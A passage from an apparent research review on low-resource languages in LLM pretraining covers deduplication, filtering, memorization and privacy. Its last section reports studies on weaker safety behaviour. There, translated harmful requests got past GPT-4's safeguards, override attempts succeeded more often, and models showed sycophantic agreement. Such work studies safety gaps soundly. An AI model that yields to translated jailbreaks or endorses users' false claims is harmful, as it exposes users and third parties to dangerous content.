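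A larger difficulty is that Feldman describes the best possible learner, whereas Lu and Zhang's model rarely learned a fact from eight exposures, let alone one. A model trained with current methods may therefore fail to learn from a unique Yoruba page even if the page is kept.

The theory also applies to pruning. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that mislabeled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training. A developer who deletes the examples that are hard for a model to learn will therefore delete some of both. A filter that examines the text has more information, since it can detect a page of repeated advertising without measuring how rare its subject is.

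### Fact frequency in twelve languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the link between frequency and recall holds outside English. They tested OLMo on 1,197 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, each in 12 languages. They approximated a fact's frequency in a language by counting the training documents that contained both names as written in that language. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of frequency and the probability of recall was 0.93 across all the languages.

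That correlation describes the average trend but predicts recall of individual facts less well. For each language, the researchers looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't.

| Language | Best cut-off (documents) | Facts classified correctly | Facts recalled despite being below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
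| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The Arabic cut-off of 3,485 exposures is far above the minimum a model needs to learn a fact. Nearly all the errors made with this cut-off were facts that the model recalled despite lower counts. The French and Spanish cut-offs are unreliable because their counts include English documents. "France" and "Paris", for example, are spelled the same in French and English. The English cut-off was only slightly more accurate than always predicting success, since the model recalled about 80 percent of the English facts.

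Liu and colleagues attribute most of the unexpected successes to cross-lingual transfer from English. Most of these successes involved names or categories with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. Languages in Latin script benefited across a wider range of facts, probably because they share more spellings with English. A model can also guess a continent correctly far more easily than a person's employer, so some of the successes may not reflect transfer.

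Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured transfer with 2,048 invented facts, so that they could control how often each appeared in each language. They trained models on two languages in equal amounts and inserted each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times per language, in varied wording. They then fitted this equation to the models' accuracy in language A:

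accuracy = α + β_A *N*_A + β_B *N*_B

*N*_A and *N*_B are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B. The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of an exposure in language B relative to one in language A. Averaged over both directions, this ratio was 0.9 percent for English and Arabic and 1.9 percent for English and Russian in models with 360 million parameters, and 5.9 percent in a model with 7 billion parameters.

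In the earlier example, a fact lost 40 of its 60 exposures. Replacing them would take about 680 exposures in a second language at the highest of these rates and more than 4,400 at the lowest. These are only rough orders of magnitude, because the equation treats every exposure as equally valuable and the recall curves contradict that. The rates could still explain why Liu and colleagues observed some transfer. A fact stated in 100,000 English documents might be worth thousands of exposures in another language, while one stated in 100 would be worth almost none.

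The main obstacle to transferring knowledge between languages appears to be that they use separate tokens. Gaber and colleagues made a copy of English in which every token had a different number, and trained a model on both versions as if they were two languages. Almost no knowledge passed between them, even though their grammar and meaning were identical. When the researchers forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, an exposure in one version became worth 83 percent of an exposure in the other. Translating Arabic word by word into English tokens before training also helped, but raised the value to only 12.6 percent.

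Neither study included a language as small as Yoruba, but their results suggest that English text is a poor substitute for deleted local text unless a fact is very common in English. English text also can't supply local facts that appear on no English page.

### Verbatim memorization in 95 languages

Models can also reproduce passages word for word, which is a different kind of memorization from knowing a fact. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shared Path* across 95 languages, using two families of multilingual models, mGPT and mT5. With mGPT, they entered the beginning of a training passage and checked whether the model produced the next 15 tokens exactly. With mT5, they hid short pieces of the passage and checked whether the model restored them. They also measured the probability each model assigned to the correct text.

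The amount of training text in a language explained memorization poorly. Many low-resource languages had lower rates than high-resource ones. Luo and colleagues then compared only languages that the model represented similarly, using this correlation:

ρ = Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ)(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ) / √(Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ)² · Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)²)

Here *m* is a language's memorization rate, *t* is its number of training tokens, and the sums run over pairs of similar languages. A negative value means the language in a pair with less training text tends to have the higher memorization rate.

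| Model | Exact text, all languages | Exact text, similar languages | Probability of text, similar languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT-101 | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| mGPT-1.3B | 0.22 | −0.49 | −0.63 |
| mGPT-13B | 0.18 | −0.13 | −0.78 |
| mT5-small | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.53 |
| mT5-base | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| mT5-large | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The pattern is consistent in the mGPT models, especially for the probability measure, but mostly absent from mT5. Luo and colleagues suggest that mT5's different architecture may be why. They chose a separate similarity cut-off for each model, so chance could explain some of the pattern, although they report the same trend over a range of cut-offs.

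Tokenizers could produce part of the effect. If a tokenizer splits each word of a small language into five tokens, 15 tokens cover only three words, which are easier to reproduce than a whole sentence. Another possible cause is the relation between the languages. Luo and colleagues argue that plentiful text in related languages lets a model rely less on memorization. A correlation across languages can't distinguish between these explanations.

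### Privacy when a small corpus is repeated

A model that recalls few facts in a small language can still reveal private information from its training text in that language. Suppose a language has 10 million tokens after filtering, and the developer gives it 300 million tokens of the training budget. Each page then appears in training 30 times. If one page contains a private person's home address, that is well within the range where Lu and Zhang's model began to recall personal details. The illustrative curve gives a recall of about 48 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for a similar English page seen once.

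Deduplication doesn't remove this risk, because the repetition comes from the training schedule, not from copies in the corpus. It can even increase the risk, since halving the corpus while keeping the same token budget would raise that page's exposures from 30 to 60.

Rates of verbatim reproduction were low on average. Even mGPT-13B, which had the highest, reproduced only 1.56 percent of test passages exactly with the longest prompts. But Luo and colleagues tested ordinary web text, not personal details, and an average over 95 languages is weak evidence of what a model will reproduce from a corpus that a developer repeats 30 times. A single exposure isn't always safe, since earlier research they cite found that GPT-2 reproduced passages that had appeared only once in its training data.

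A developer can lower the risk by removing personal information before training or by limiting the number of passes. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single example, offers stronger protection, but Feldman's theory predicts that it reduces accuracy most for rare groups. Limiting passes has a similar drawback. Reducing them from 30 to 5 would make the address harder to extract, but the model would also train only five times on the sole Yoruba page about a local illness.

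## Do models trained on deduplicated or filtered text know fewer rare facts?

Researchers have often trained models on the same text before and after deduplication or filtering, but they have mostly compared average prediction error or scores on general exams. Only one of the detailed comparisons below includes trivia questions, and those are in English.

### What the early case for deduplication left out

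In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four English datasets for repeated text. They used MinHash to find near-duplicate documents and a suffix array to find passages of at least 50 tokens that were repeated word for word. A suffix array lists every position in a dataset in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This places identical passages next to each other, so a single scan can find them.

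| Dataset | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word (single sentences from news) | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| English Wikipedia | 0.4% | 2.8% |

In C4, one 61-word sentence about wedding design occurred more than 60,000 times.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and on two deduplicated versions of it, and had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass over the data, 1.9 percent of the output from the model trained on the original C4 belonged to long passages copied from its training text. The share fell to 0.19 percent with MinHash deduplication and to 0.14 percent with suffix-array deduplication. Deduplication did not worsen perplexity on other datasets and sometimes improved it. They concluded that it had "no observed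 disadvantages".

However, they did not check whether the models had lost facts, and they acknowledged later in the paper that they had not investigated negative consequences. They named closed-book question answering, in which a model must answer from memory, as a task that requires memorization. They also counted every copied passage as a fault, whether it was a phone number or a well-known quotation.

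Two of their findings suggest that the models lost some knowledge. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 and Wikipedia was computer-generated and differed only in names, dates and similar details, like the Pangasinan articles about regions. The models trained on deduplicated text also had higher perplexity on held-out texts that had duplicates in the training data, so they had learned the repeated material less well. This is a drawback when that material contains useful facts, though it is welcome for advertising.

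### What repetition costs the rest of the model

Keeping the duplicates also has drawbacks. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on English educational web text. In every run with repetition, 90 percent of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10 percent came from a smaller set of documents repeated *R* times. As *R* increased, this set got smaller, so the total amount of repeated text stayed the same.

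Prediction error on unseen text was highest at intermediate values of *R*. For the largest model, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a set of 4.5 million tokens. With that repetition, it performed only as well as a model trained without repetition using 67 percent as much computation. If the repeated text had been merely useless, it would have wasted about 10 percent of the computation, so the repetition must have made the model worse at using the rest of its data.

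A tiny set repeated thousands of times does less damage, probably because the model memorizes it and then has little left to learn from it. A large set repeated twice is almost like fresh text. A set between these extremes is large enough to use up much of the model's capacity and appears often enough to influence what the model learns. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a linear regression that leaves out some relevant variables. Every copy of an example has the same values for the missing variables, so the regression fits a coincidence in that example as if it were a real relationship.

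Deduplication could therefore help a model learn rare facts by freeing capacity, but Chudnovsky and colleagues measured only prediction error, which can improve while recall of particular facts gets worse. Chang and colleagues found that models forget facts faster when they learn them from repeated copies of a text than from paraphrases, and they offer this as one explanation for the benefits of deduplication.

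A model may also learn a fact from far fewer repetitions than the number that harms it most. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a trend that gives a most harmful repeat count of about 1,100 for a model the size of Lu and Zhang's, which recalled about 80 percent of facts after only 100 exposures. A developer could remove the most harmful repetition from such a model's training data and still leave enough copies for it to learn from. The most harmful repeat count falls as models grow, which narrows this margin, although larger models probably also need fewer exposures.

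### How many copies should a developer keep?

Researchers at Tencent made the comparison with trivia questions in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 6.28 trillion tokens from English web pages that a classifier had labeled educational. MinHash reduced it to 1.01 trillion, a much larger cut than in most of the collections described earlier, presumably because FineWeb-Edu's developers had removed duplicates only within each crawl.

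The researchers then looked for repeated passages inside the remaining documents. They split the text at line breaks and sentence ends, joined very short pieces together, and counted how often each passage occurred. Before counting, they replaced dates, prices and other numbers with placeholders so that copies of a template would match even if their numbers differed.

The researchers' rule for how many copies to keep imitates a side effect of deduplicating with suffix arrays. Building a suffix array for an entire web corpus takes too much computation, so developers usually divide the corpus into parts and search each one separately. In the simplified version they analyzed, if a passage occurs more than once in a part, the software deletes all its copies from that part. If a passage has only three copies in the corpus, they will probably fall in different parts and all be kept, while a passage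 with thousands of copies will lose nearly all of them.

The researchers turned this accident into a formula. If a passage occurs *C* times and is *L* characters long, the number of copies to keep is

*T*(*C*, *L*) = 1 + (*g*(*C*) − 1) · α(*L*), rounded up

where *g*(*C*) = *C* · 0.97^(*C* − 1) is the average number of copies that would survive a random division into about 33 parts. The factor α(*L*) = 1 − *L*/512 reduces this number for longer passages, and is zero for those of 512 characters or more. Long repeated passages are more likely to be templates or copied pages, while short ones may be ordinary phrases. The formula gives these results:

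| Copies in the corpus | Kept if 100 characters long | Kept if 400 characters long | Kept if 600 characters long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 33 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some extra copies survive because the software deletes a run of neighboring passages only if it adds up to at least 100 characters.

The researchers trained a model on each version of the data for 295 billion tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and TriviaQA (quiz questions). The last column is the average over these two tests and six others, which cover reasoning, mathematics and school subjects.

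| Deduplication | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original collection | 25.87 | 78.75 | 51.89 |
| Documents (MinHash) | 27.65 | 77.92 | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays | 28.67 | 78.06 | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 24.32 | 77.36 | 52.14 |
| Copies kept by frequency and length, without MinHash | 27.01 | 78.06 | 52.92 |
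| MinHash, then copies kept by frequency and length | 28.14 | 78.89 | 52.90 |

The model trained on one copy of each passage scored lowest on both trivia tests. Its average over all eight tests was still slightly higher than that of the model trained without extra deduplication, because it did better on mathematics and school subjects. The average alone therefore doesn't show the drop in trivia scores.

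The placeholders may explain part of the loss, because sentences that differ only in a year or a population figure count as copies. The frequency-and-length rule uses the same placeholders but keeps most copies of a short sentence that occurs only a few times. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Document deduplication with MinHash raised one trivia score and lowered the other. Training covered less than one full pass over any version of the data, so deduplication raised the chance that a page with no copies appeared in training from about 5 percent to 29 percent. By the earlier calculation, texts with fewer than about six copies appeared in training more often after deduplication, and texts with more copies appeared less often. Many of the answers in these tests probably appear on far more than six pages, so the scores are weak evidence about facts that appear on only one.

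These differences are too small to support firm conclusions. The standard Natural Questions test set has 3,610 questions, so a score of 26 percent has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1 point if the errors are independent. The 1.8-point gain from document deduplication could therefore be chance. The 3.8-point gap between keeping one copy and keeping copies by frequency and length is harder to attribute to chance. But the researchers report only one training run for each version, and retraining the same model with the text in a different order could also change the scores. On TriviaQA, all six versions score within about 1.5 points of one another.

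The models may also have been able to answer many of the questions before the experiment began. After training on this English collection, they answered 51 to 54 percent of the questions in a Chinese-language exam correctly, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. This suggests that they had already been trained on other text. If so, the experiment measured how each version of the data changed existing knowledge, and it probably understates the effect on a model trained from scratch.

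### When unfiltered text wins

Quality filtering has a stronger record than deduplication on general tests. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens beat models trained on a random sample in eight tests. But strict filtering may not give the best results on knowledge tests. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, says that training on an English web subset five times the size of FineWeb-Edu gave better results on knowledge benchmarks than training on FineWeb-Edu. The two subsets came from different filters, so size may not explain the better results.

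Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether filtering would still help a developer with unlimited computation. They took random samples of Common Crawl that contained 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with the output of five filters:

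| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two English stop words | 50.4% |
| Limits on repeated text | 45.3% |
| English identification | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (the three rules above and others) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a learned filter) | 2.1% |

They trained each model for various lengths of time, repeating the text as needed, and measured prediction error on three English datasets. With little computation, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions, and it did so sooner for larger models.

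With a larger sample, unfiltered text took more passes to overtake RefinedWeb. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this took about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to a pool of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered Common Crawl would become the better training set at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They cite an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current training runs, one two-thousandth of that amount, so English filters should remain useful for some time.

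Large models could learn even from documents whose words were in random order. When the researchers added such documents to the training data, a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better than it had without them, except with the largest amount, for which training stopped too early to tell. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris", so it carries some information about the connection between them.

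A simple model in the paper shows what a filter does to a single fact. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the text relevant to a question gives the right answer, and that a trained model gives each answer in proportion to how often it appears. If a filter keeps a fraction *a* of the correct text and *b* of the incorrect text, the probability of the right answer becomes

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Filtering helps only if *a*, the share of correct text kept, is greater than *b*, the share of incorrect text kept. With *p* at 0.9, a filter that keeps 2 percent of the correct text and 1 percent of the incorrect text raises the probability to about 95 percent. If the two rates are reversed, the probability falls to 82 percent. If the filter deletes every correct page and leaves an incorrect one, it falls to zero. The filter's effect in this model depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so the model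 doesn't account for the many exposures a real language model may need to learn a fact.

Mohri and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. A filter can therefore improve accuracy only slightly in these subjects, but could reduce it considerably by deleting too many correct pages. Whether this holds for rare subjects in small languages is unknown.

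The experiments provide little evidence about low-resource languages because all three test datasets were in English. The English filter rejected about 72 percent of the sample, so most of the unfiltered text was presumably in other languages or was junk. Large models trained on the unfiltered text still did well in English, but the researchers didn't measure what those models had learned in the other languages. The samples were also small enough to contain few duplicates, so the results can't be extended to deduplication.

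### Two languages in which filtering helped

Developers working in German who filter strictly run out of text and must repeat it, a problem that English developers can usually avoid. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) tested whether strict filtering is worth the repetition, using 496 million German documents from the collection by Penedo and colleagues. They trained classifiers to judge whether a document was coherent, informative and educational, then trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens from each selection. The table also includes AA High, another research group's selection from the same collection.

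| Selection | Different tokens | Passes | MMLU | ARC-Easy | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 billion | 1 | 27.13 | 41.10 | 34.35 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 1 | 27.06 | 42.74 | 36.48 |
| Informative | 65 billion | 1.5 | 28.29 | 46.20 | 38.04 |
| Educational | 33 billion | 3.0 | 28.64 | 50.91 | 38.62 |
| All three | 28 billion | 3.6 | 28.97 | 50.55 | 39.24 |
| AA High | 21 billion | 4.8 | 26.55 | 39.83 | 33.14 |

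A model trained on the documents that passed all three filters, about 5 percent of the total, scored 4.9 points higher than one trained on the random sample. For models with 1 billion parameters, the gap was 5.1 points. The smaller model kept its lead when the researchers doubled the training budget to 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 passes over the filtered text.

These scores are very weak evidence about factual knowledge. The largest gain was on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, every model scored within about 4 points of the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

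AA High's poor results also show that repeating a small selection isn't enough. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute these results to the weaker models that the other group used to judge documents. They caution that their own method relies on multilingual models as judges, which may be less reliable in other languages. A developer filtering Yoruba text would face this problem more severely, because the judge may be barely competent in Yoruba.

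Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, continued training Llama-2-7B on 6.43 billion tokens of Romanian educational text. The resulting model did better on Romanian translations of three common tests than Llama-2-7B further trained on an equal amount of unfiltered text.

Filtering also changed the mix of topics differently in Romanian and English. Food and dining made up a similar share of the unfiltered text in both languages. After filtering for educational value, that share rose in Romanian and fell in English, while science, mathematics and technology were much scarcer in Romanian than in English. A classifier trained to apply the same educational scale can therefore favor different knowledge in different languages, and a developer who checks only the English selection would not notice.

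### What a learned filter rewards

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain how a filter can raise test scores while making a model worse at predicting good text. For a document *x*, an ideal classifier trained to separate a set of good documents from ordinary web text gives the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

where *p*_good and *p*_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the good set and on the web. A document of a kind that makes up 2 percent of the good set and 1 percent of the web scores 0.67. A kind that makes up only 0.5 percent of the good set scores 0.91 if its share of the web is 0.05 percent. The filter prefers the second kind, although it is less typical of the good set, because it is even less typical of the web.

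The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. With most of the good sets, ARC-Easy scores generally rose as the filter became stricter. But the models' predictions of the good set itself usually improved at first and then got worse. With two of the good sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the good set less well than models trained on unfiltered web text.

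To find out why, they divided one dataset, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by the filter's scores. As the filter became stricter, models improved steadily on the highest-scoring group and became much worse on the lowest-scoring one. The lowest-scoring documents resembled ordinary web text, but they came from a source the researchers had chosen for its quality. The tests favored the kind of document that the filter kept, so the test results did not show the loss.

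The formula also gives a document a higher score for being rare on the web, provided that the good set contains something similar. An article on an uncommon disease could score very highly if the good set includes medical articles. If the good set contains nothing like it, the score will be close to zero. The score of a Yoruba page about a local illness therefore depends on which examples people chose for the good set. Real classifiers only approximate the formula, and they may score an unfamiliar kind of page almost arbitrarily.

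Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using such filters to remove bad text at scale instead of selecting a tiny "golden" subset. That would be better for preserving rare knowledge, because a mild filter deletes a useful page only if it scores the page far too low.

### Which result applies to a small language?

The German and English results conflict less than they seem to. The German collection has about 385 billion tokens, so the model trained on a random sample saw about a quarter of it, or half with the doubled budget. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a model of similar or larger size needed ten passes before a much smaller unfiltered sample became the better choice. The German models were far from that point. The German results are also test scores, while Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on prediction error. Nait Saada and colleagues found that these two measures can move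 in opposite directions.

Filtering helps most when a developer has more text than it has the compute to train on, because each poor page then takes the place of a better one. When text is scarce and the model is large, the developer can train on all of the text several times, so deleting a page doesn't make room for a new one.

Low-resource languages are in the second situation. For a language with 10 million tokens of text, 50 passes total 500 million tokens, about a sixty-thousandth of the 30 trillion on which Poolside trained its models. The crossover should also come early, since the smallest sample reached it in the fewest passes. By this reasoning, developers should filter text in low-resource languages lightly, even if strict filtering helps in German.

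There is some evidence against this. Removing about two thirds of the text labelled Swahili improved the test scores of the models that Penedo and colleagues trained, probably because much of that text was not Swahili. Those models had 1.46 billion parameters, well above the size at which unfiltered text began to give better results in English. The tests or the length of training may explain the difference from English, but Swahili is the only low-resource language in these comparisons, and its result favors removing mislabelled text. The result doesn't support rejecting genuine Swahili pages for their style.

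Many passes over the same text also bring back the problem of repetition. If the trend fitted by Chudnovsky and colleagues extends to a model with 1 billion parameters, repetition does the most damage at about 50 repeats. But their repeated text made up a tenth of all training, and a small language usually makes up far less. Repeating that language's text would therefore probably do little damage to the model as a whole, but this doesn't show how well the model would learn the language.

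General benchmarks include too few rare facts to show whether deduplication or filtering reduces a model's knowledge of them. If 5 percent of a test's questions concern rare facts and filtering cuts a model's recall of them from 40 to 20 percent, the overall score falls by only one point, which is about the size of the differences between the averages in the Tencent comparison. If better reading or arithmetic added a point, the overall score would not change.

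Another difficulty is that the German and Romanian researchers both used translated English tests, which can't include local facts that no English writer has recorded. *PretrainRL* (2026) reports that commercial models with strong reasoning skills still do poorly on PopQA, an English test of little-known facts. None of the studies described here used PopQA to compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered text.

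A better experiment would use invented facts, as Lu and Zhang did. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying memorization and the learning of facts, also uses them. Researchers could add such facts to Swahili web pages before any processing, at known frequencies and in several styles, including templates and informal posts. After running the usual deduplication and filters, they could train one model on the processed pages and another on the unprocessed pages, with the same budget. They could then question both models in Swahili. Recording which facts survived the processing would distinguish facts that were deleted from facts that the model saw too rarely to learn.

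## How much less safely do models behave in low-resource languages?

The first widely cited measurements date from 2023. Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the English originals. Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to misuse them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites both results as evidence that safety behavior transfers poorly between languages, but developers have since replaced the models tested.

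Later studies mostly find a gap in the same direction. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety protections remain significantly weaker in low-resource languages. They selected the studies from about 1,500 search results with the help of keyword filters and a language model. The review doesn't estimate an average gap, and the studies differ in their models, languages and definitions of a harmful answer. Researchers who find no gap may also be less likely to publish.

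### How large is the refusal gap?

One of the few safety tests in African languages found a very large gap with English. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent 14 harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash in each of four West African languages, and matching requests in English. Google has since released newer models.

| Language | Refusal rate | Approximate refusals out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 13 |
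| Yoruba | 55% | 8 |
| Igbo | 50% | 7 |
| Hausa | 40% | 6 |
| Igala | 35% | 5 |

Faruna also defines the share of English refusal behavior lost in language *L* as 1 − *R*_L/*R*_EN, where *R* is the refusal rate. For Igala the formula gives 0.61, but the published value is 0.55, which is the difference between the English and Igala rates.

Faruna argues that the order of the languages matches how much text each has online, but the order could easily be chance. Neighboring languages in the table differ by only about one request. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if ten languages all have a true error rate of 10 percent and are tested on 100 cases each, the best and worst will still differ by 9.2 points on average. By a similar calculation, if four languages all have a true refusal rate of 45 percent and are tested on 14 independent requests each, the highest and lowest will typically differ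 by about 27 points, which is more than the 20-point gap among Faruna's four languages.

The gap between English and the four languages together is too large to be chance, but the test's design may have produced much of it. The English requests were direct, while those in the other languages had a cultural or historical framing, so the comparison mixes the effect of language with that of framing. Faruna's software detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I can't", so it counted a longer refusal written entirely in Yoruba as compliance. Faruna acknowledges this weakness but doesn't report how many refusals the software missed.

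Government AI institutes found a smaller gap in a larger test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Speakers of each language judged whether the responses were acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful to someone intending harm.

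The average acceptability rate was 85.1 percent for one model and 73.7 percent for the other. Every language was within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. The gap didn't closely follow resource level:

- Protection against override attempts was weakest overall. For at least one of the models, only about half the responses in this category were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili.
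- In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single category.
- In Cantonese, the models did about as well as in English.
- On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages. The best of these was ahead of English by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

These results can't be compared directly with Faruna's. The institutes included some harmless prompts, which make any gap in how models handle harmful ones look smaller, and none of their languages has as little text as Igala. They also ran most tests only once. The results are older than the report's date suggests, since the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its page on the exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, in February 2025. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still used the exercise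 as an example in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, an issue brief that warns that safety training can degrade in lower-resource languages.

### Agreement with users

A model can also behave unsafely by endorsing a user's false or dangerous opinion, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters for sycophancy in 38 languages. They prepared 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, and machine-translated them. Each prompt had two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused.

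The researchers compared how predictable the two replies were to each model, averaging over tokens as perplexity does, and counted a result as sycophantic if the agreeing reply was more predictable. The models wrote no replies themselves, so nobody had to judge badly written answers. The low-resource group includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, so it is broader than the one Deng and colleagues used. A third group contains five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data developers use to train models to follow instructions.

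| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sarvam-M, which is designed for Indian languages, and Gemma 3 both did as well in the low-resource group as in the high-resource one, but much worse in the third group. A small model can therefore avoid a gap between high- and low-resource languages, at least in languages that its developer has deliberately supported.

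The highest rates in the table, 45 to 57 percent, may reflect incomprehension more than a tendency to agree, because a model that understood neither reply would pick the agreeing one about half the time. Shah and colleagues found that the gap was about as large for dangerous topics as for neutral ones (19.8 and 18.2 points with Qwen 2.5, for example). They see this as safety training failing to protect users where it matters most, but a model that was guessing would also do equally badly on every topic.

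Several models picked the agreeing reply more than 70 percent of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is more than unbiased guessing would produce. This still might not be real agreement, because the replies were fixed. If the agreeing replies in Khmer used more common words, a model that understood neither reply would consistently pick them.

Shah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to tokenizers that split words into many pieces. However, they measured splitting by counting the tokens between spaces, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words. This exaggerates how much tokenizers split words in those languages, so the link between splitting and sycophancy is weak evidence that one causes the other.

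### Models that moderate other models

Developers often add a guard model, which reads a user's request or a chatbot's answer and flags harmful content. Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models, a keyword list and an older type of toxicity classifier on hate-speech test cases in eleven languages. Native speakers had written or checked the cases. Some were hateful but contained no slurs or insults, and others were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it.

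The table shows how well the guard models and native speakers separated hateful cases from harmless ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hateful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. The native speakers' score is the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and their accuracy on harmless cases.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Native speakers |
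|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger guard models did much better than the smallest one in nine of the eleven languages, but hardly any better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 9 percent of the hateful cases in English, 63 percent in Arabic and 77 percent in Hindi. The gap between the best and worst languages was about 69 points, compared with about 24 expected by chance. More capable models can therefore improve very little in some languages, even ones they officially support. PolyGuard's training data includes both Arabic and Hindi.

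A guard model can also fail by flagging harmless messages. PolyGuard flagged 69 percent of the harmless Arabic cases, its highest rate in any language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. Reporting only one type of error can be misleading. The keyword list missed every hateful Hindi case because its Hindi entries were in a different script, but it would look perfect if judged only on the harmless Hindi cases, none of which it flagged.

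None of the eleven languages in this study is low-resource, so the gaps may be larger in languages that are. The guard models were also designed to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. All the researchers are affiliated with a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behavior online, though they didn't test its products and have released their code and results.

### Has the gap narrowed in frontier models?

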